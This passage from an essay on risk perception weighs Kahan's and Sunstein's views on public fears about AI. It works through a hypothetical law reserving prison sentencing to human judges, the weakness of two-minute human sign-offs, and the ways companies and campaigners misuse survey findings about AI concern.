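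Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, insisted that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing culturally grounded beliefs about risk as products of faulty reasoning. But they conceded that they had overstated their position if they seemed to say that democracies must respect every such belief, however wrong, and by then the two sides of the debate were closer than the titles of their papers suggest.

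Kahan had already raised a different difficulty for his own side, which is that some of the values behind public fears are unjust. He gives the example of a patient who accepts the many larger risks of an operation but demands to know whether the surgeon has HIV, because the patient condemns the people he associates with the disease. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan even suggests that the dry language of costs and benefits might be useful because it hides conflicts over values and so keeps groups from using the law to condemn one another. He says he is "very uncertain and ambivalent" about whether that justifies Sunstein's programme.

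An openly symbolic concern about AI is easier to defend than most of the fears in this dispute. Someone who says friendship with a program isn't friendship has stated a value, and under Sunstein's own principle, a democracy has reason to listen. The hard case is someone who says AI makes dangerous mistakes, but believes it mainly because he dislikes what AI does to human standing. His stated concern is about a realistic threat, but his motive is symbolic and his factual belief may be false.

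### A rule that only humans may send people to prison

Suppose a law allows only human judges to sentence people to prison. Suppose also that careful research finds that human judges wrongly imprison 20 of every 1,000 defendants, while an AI system wrongly imprisons 12. In a country with 50,000 defendants a year, the law would cause 400 extra wrongful imprisonments a year.

A follower of Sunstein would begin with those 400 people, who lose years of their lives so that others can have the satisfaction of seeing a person on the bench. Many supporters of the law probably believe that machines make more mistakes, and they would change their minds if they trusted the research. The analyst could also count the value people place on a human judge by asking how much extra tax they would pay to keep one. If they would pay very little, the law would look like a harmful superstition.

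A follower of Kahan would reply that a prison sentence is a community's condemnation of what someone has done, as well as a prediction, and that the defendant may be entitled to condemnation, or mercy, from someone who can understand what prison means. Lowering the error rate doesn't address that objection. Putting a price on it doesn't either, because a person who thinks it wrong for a machine to imprison people isn't saying how much they would pay to prevent it. Experts also have to decide what counts as an error. They may agree on whether a defendant committed the crime, but no test can establish whether a three-year sentence was too long.

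Both arguments are good, and they apply to different supporters of the law. A survey could separate them by asking, "If you were convinced that the AI system wrongly imprisoned fewer people than judges do, would you still want a human to decide?" The government can answer those who say no by publishing the error rates and letting independent researchers check them. Those who say yes are expressing a value that deserves a place in the debate, but they should have to say that a human judge is worth 400 wrongful imprisonments a year, which some of them may find they can't do.

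The survey would be an imperfect guide. Cultural cognition implies that people resist facts that count against their values, so many will struggle to imagine being convinced. Others will have reasons that the law shouldn't serve. For example, a man might prefer human judges because he expects them to be lenient towards people who look like him. An open question about reasons would reveal a few such motives, though not many people would admit to that one.

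Some policies may also satisfy both groups. Kahan recommends policies that carry several meanings, so that people with different values can support them. His example is tradable pollution permits, which let people who trust markets accept information about how to clean the air. A court could have the AI system look for likely errors before a human judge decides. That might prevent some of the 400 wrongful imprisonments while leaving condemnation to a person.

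If each judge had two minutes to approve the system's recommendation, the law would keep a human in the courtroom, but the system would in effect make the decision. The law would then fail the people who wanted someone to understand the defendant, and it would do little for accuracy. To address a symbolic concern, a rule therefore has to specify what the person does, how long they have, and whether they can overrule the system without having to enter a justification.

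### Two misuses

Both sides in debates about AI can misuse research on threat. For example, a company might cite a finding that people who oppose automated diagnosis feel that AI threatens human uniqueness, and conclude that their objections are really about identity and need no answer. But the motive for a belief doesn't make it false. If the opponents also say that the system misses tumours in patients with dark skin, somebody has to check whether it does. Even if a concern is wholly symbolic, that isn't a reason to ignore it.

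A survey finding describes an average. If symbolic threat predicts concern about AI in a survey of 5,000 people, many of them may still be concerned only about their wages. A healthcare company can't tell from a regression why a particular patient has complained.

Campaigners are more likely to cite concern as proof of danger. A headline that 73 per cent of Americans are concerned about human survival gives politicians good reason to pay attention to the subject, but it is almost no evidence about whether an AI system can escape human control. Most respondents have no special knowledge of that, and many have heard the same few news stories.

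People's reports of what has happened to them are better evidence of present harm than their forecasts. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 2 per cent of voters said they had already lost a job to AI, though employees don't always know why they were let go. The same survey found that 76 per cent wanted a federal law requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Such reports would give a better count than any poll, as long as employers were honest about the cause.

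The misuse becomes circular when campaigners cite public concern that they helped to create. Trippenbach and colleagues note that vivid stories, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, lead people to think such events are more common than they may be. They recommend using these stories to make AI a more important political issue, however common the events are. Campaigners can legitimately tell the public about a real death. But if a poll then finds that more people think chatbots are dangerous, the increase is evidence that the story spread, and campaigners still need data from coroners and hospitals to establish how many people have died.
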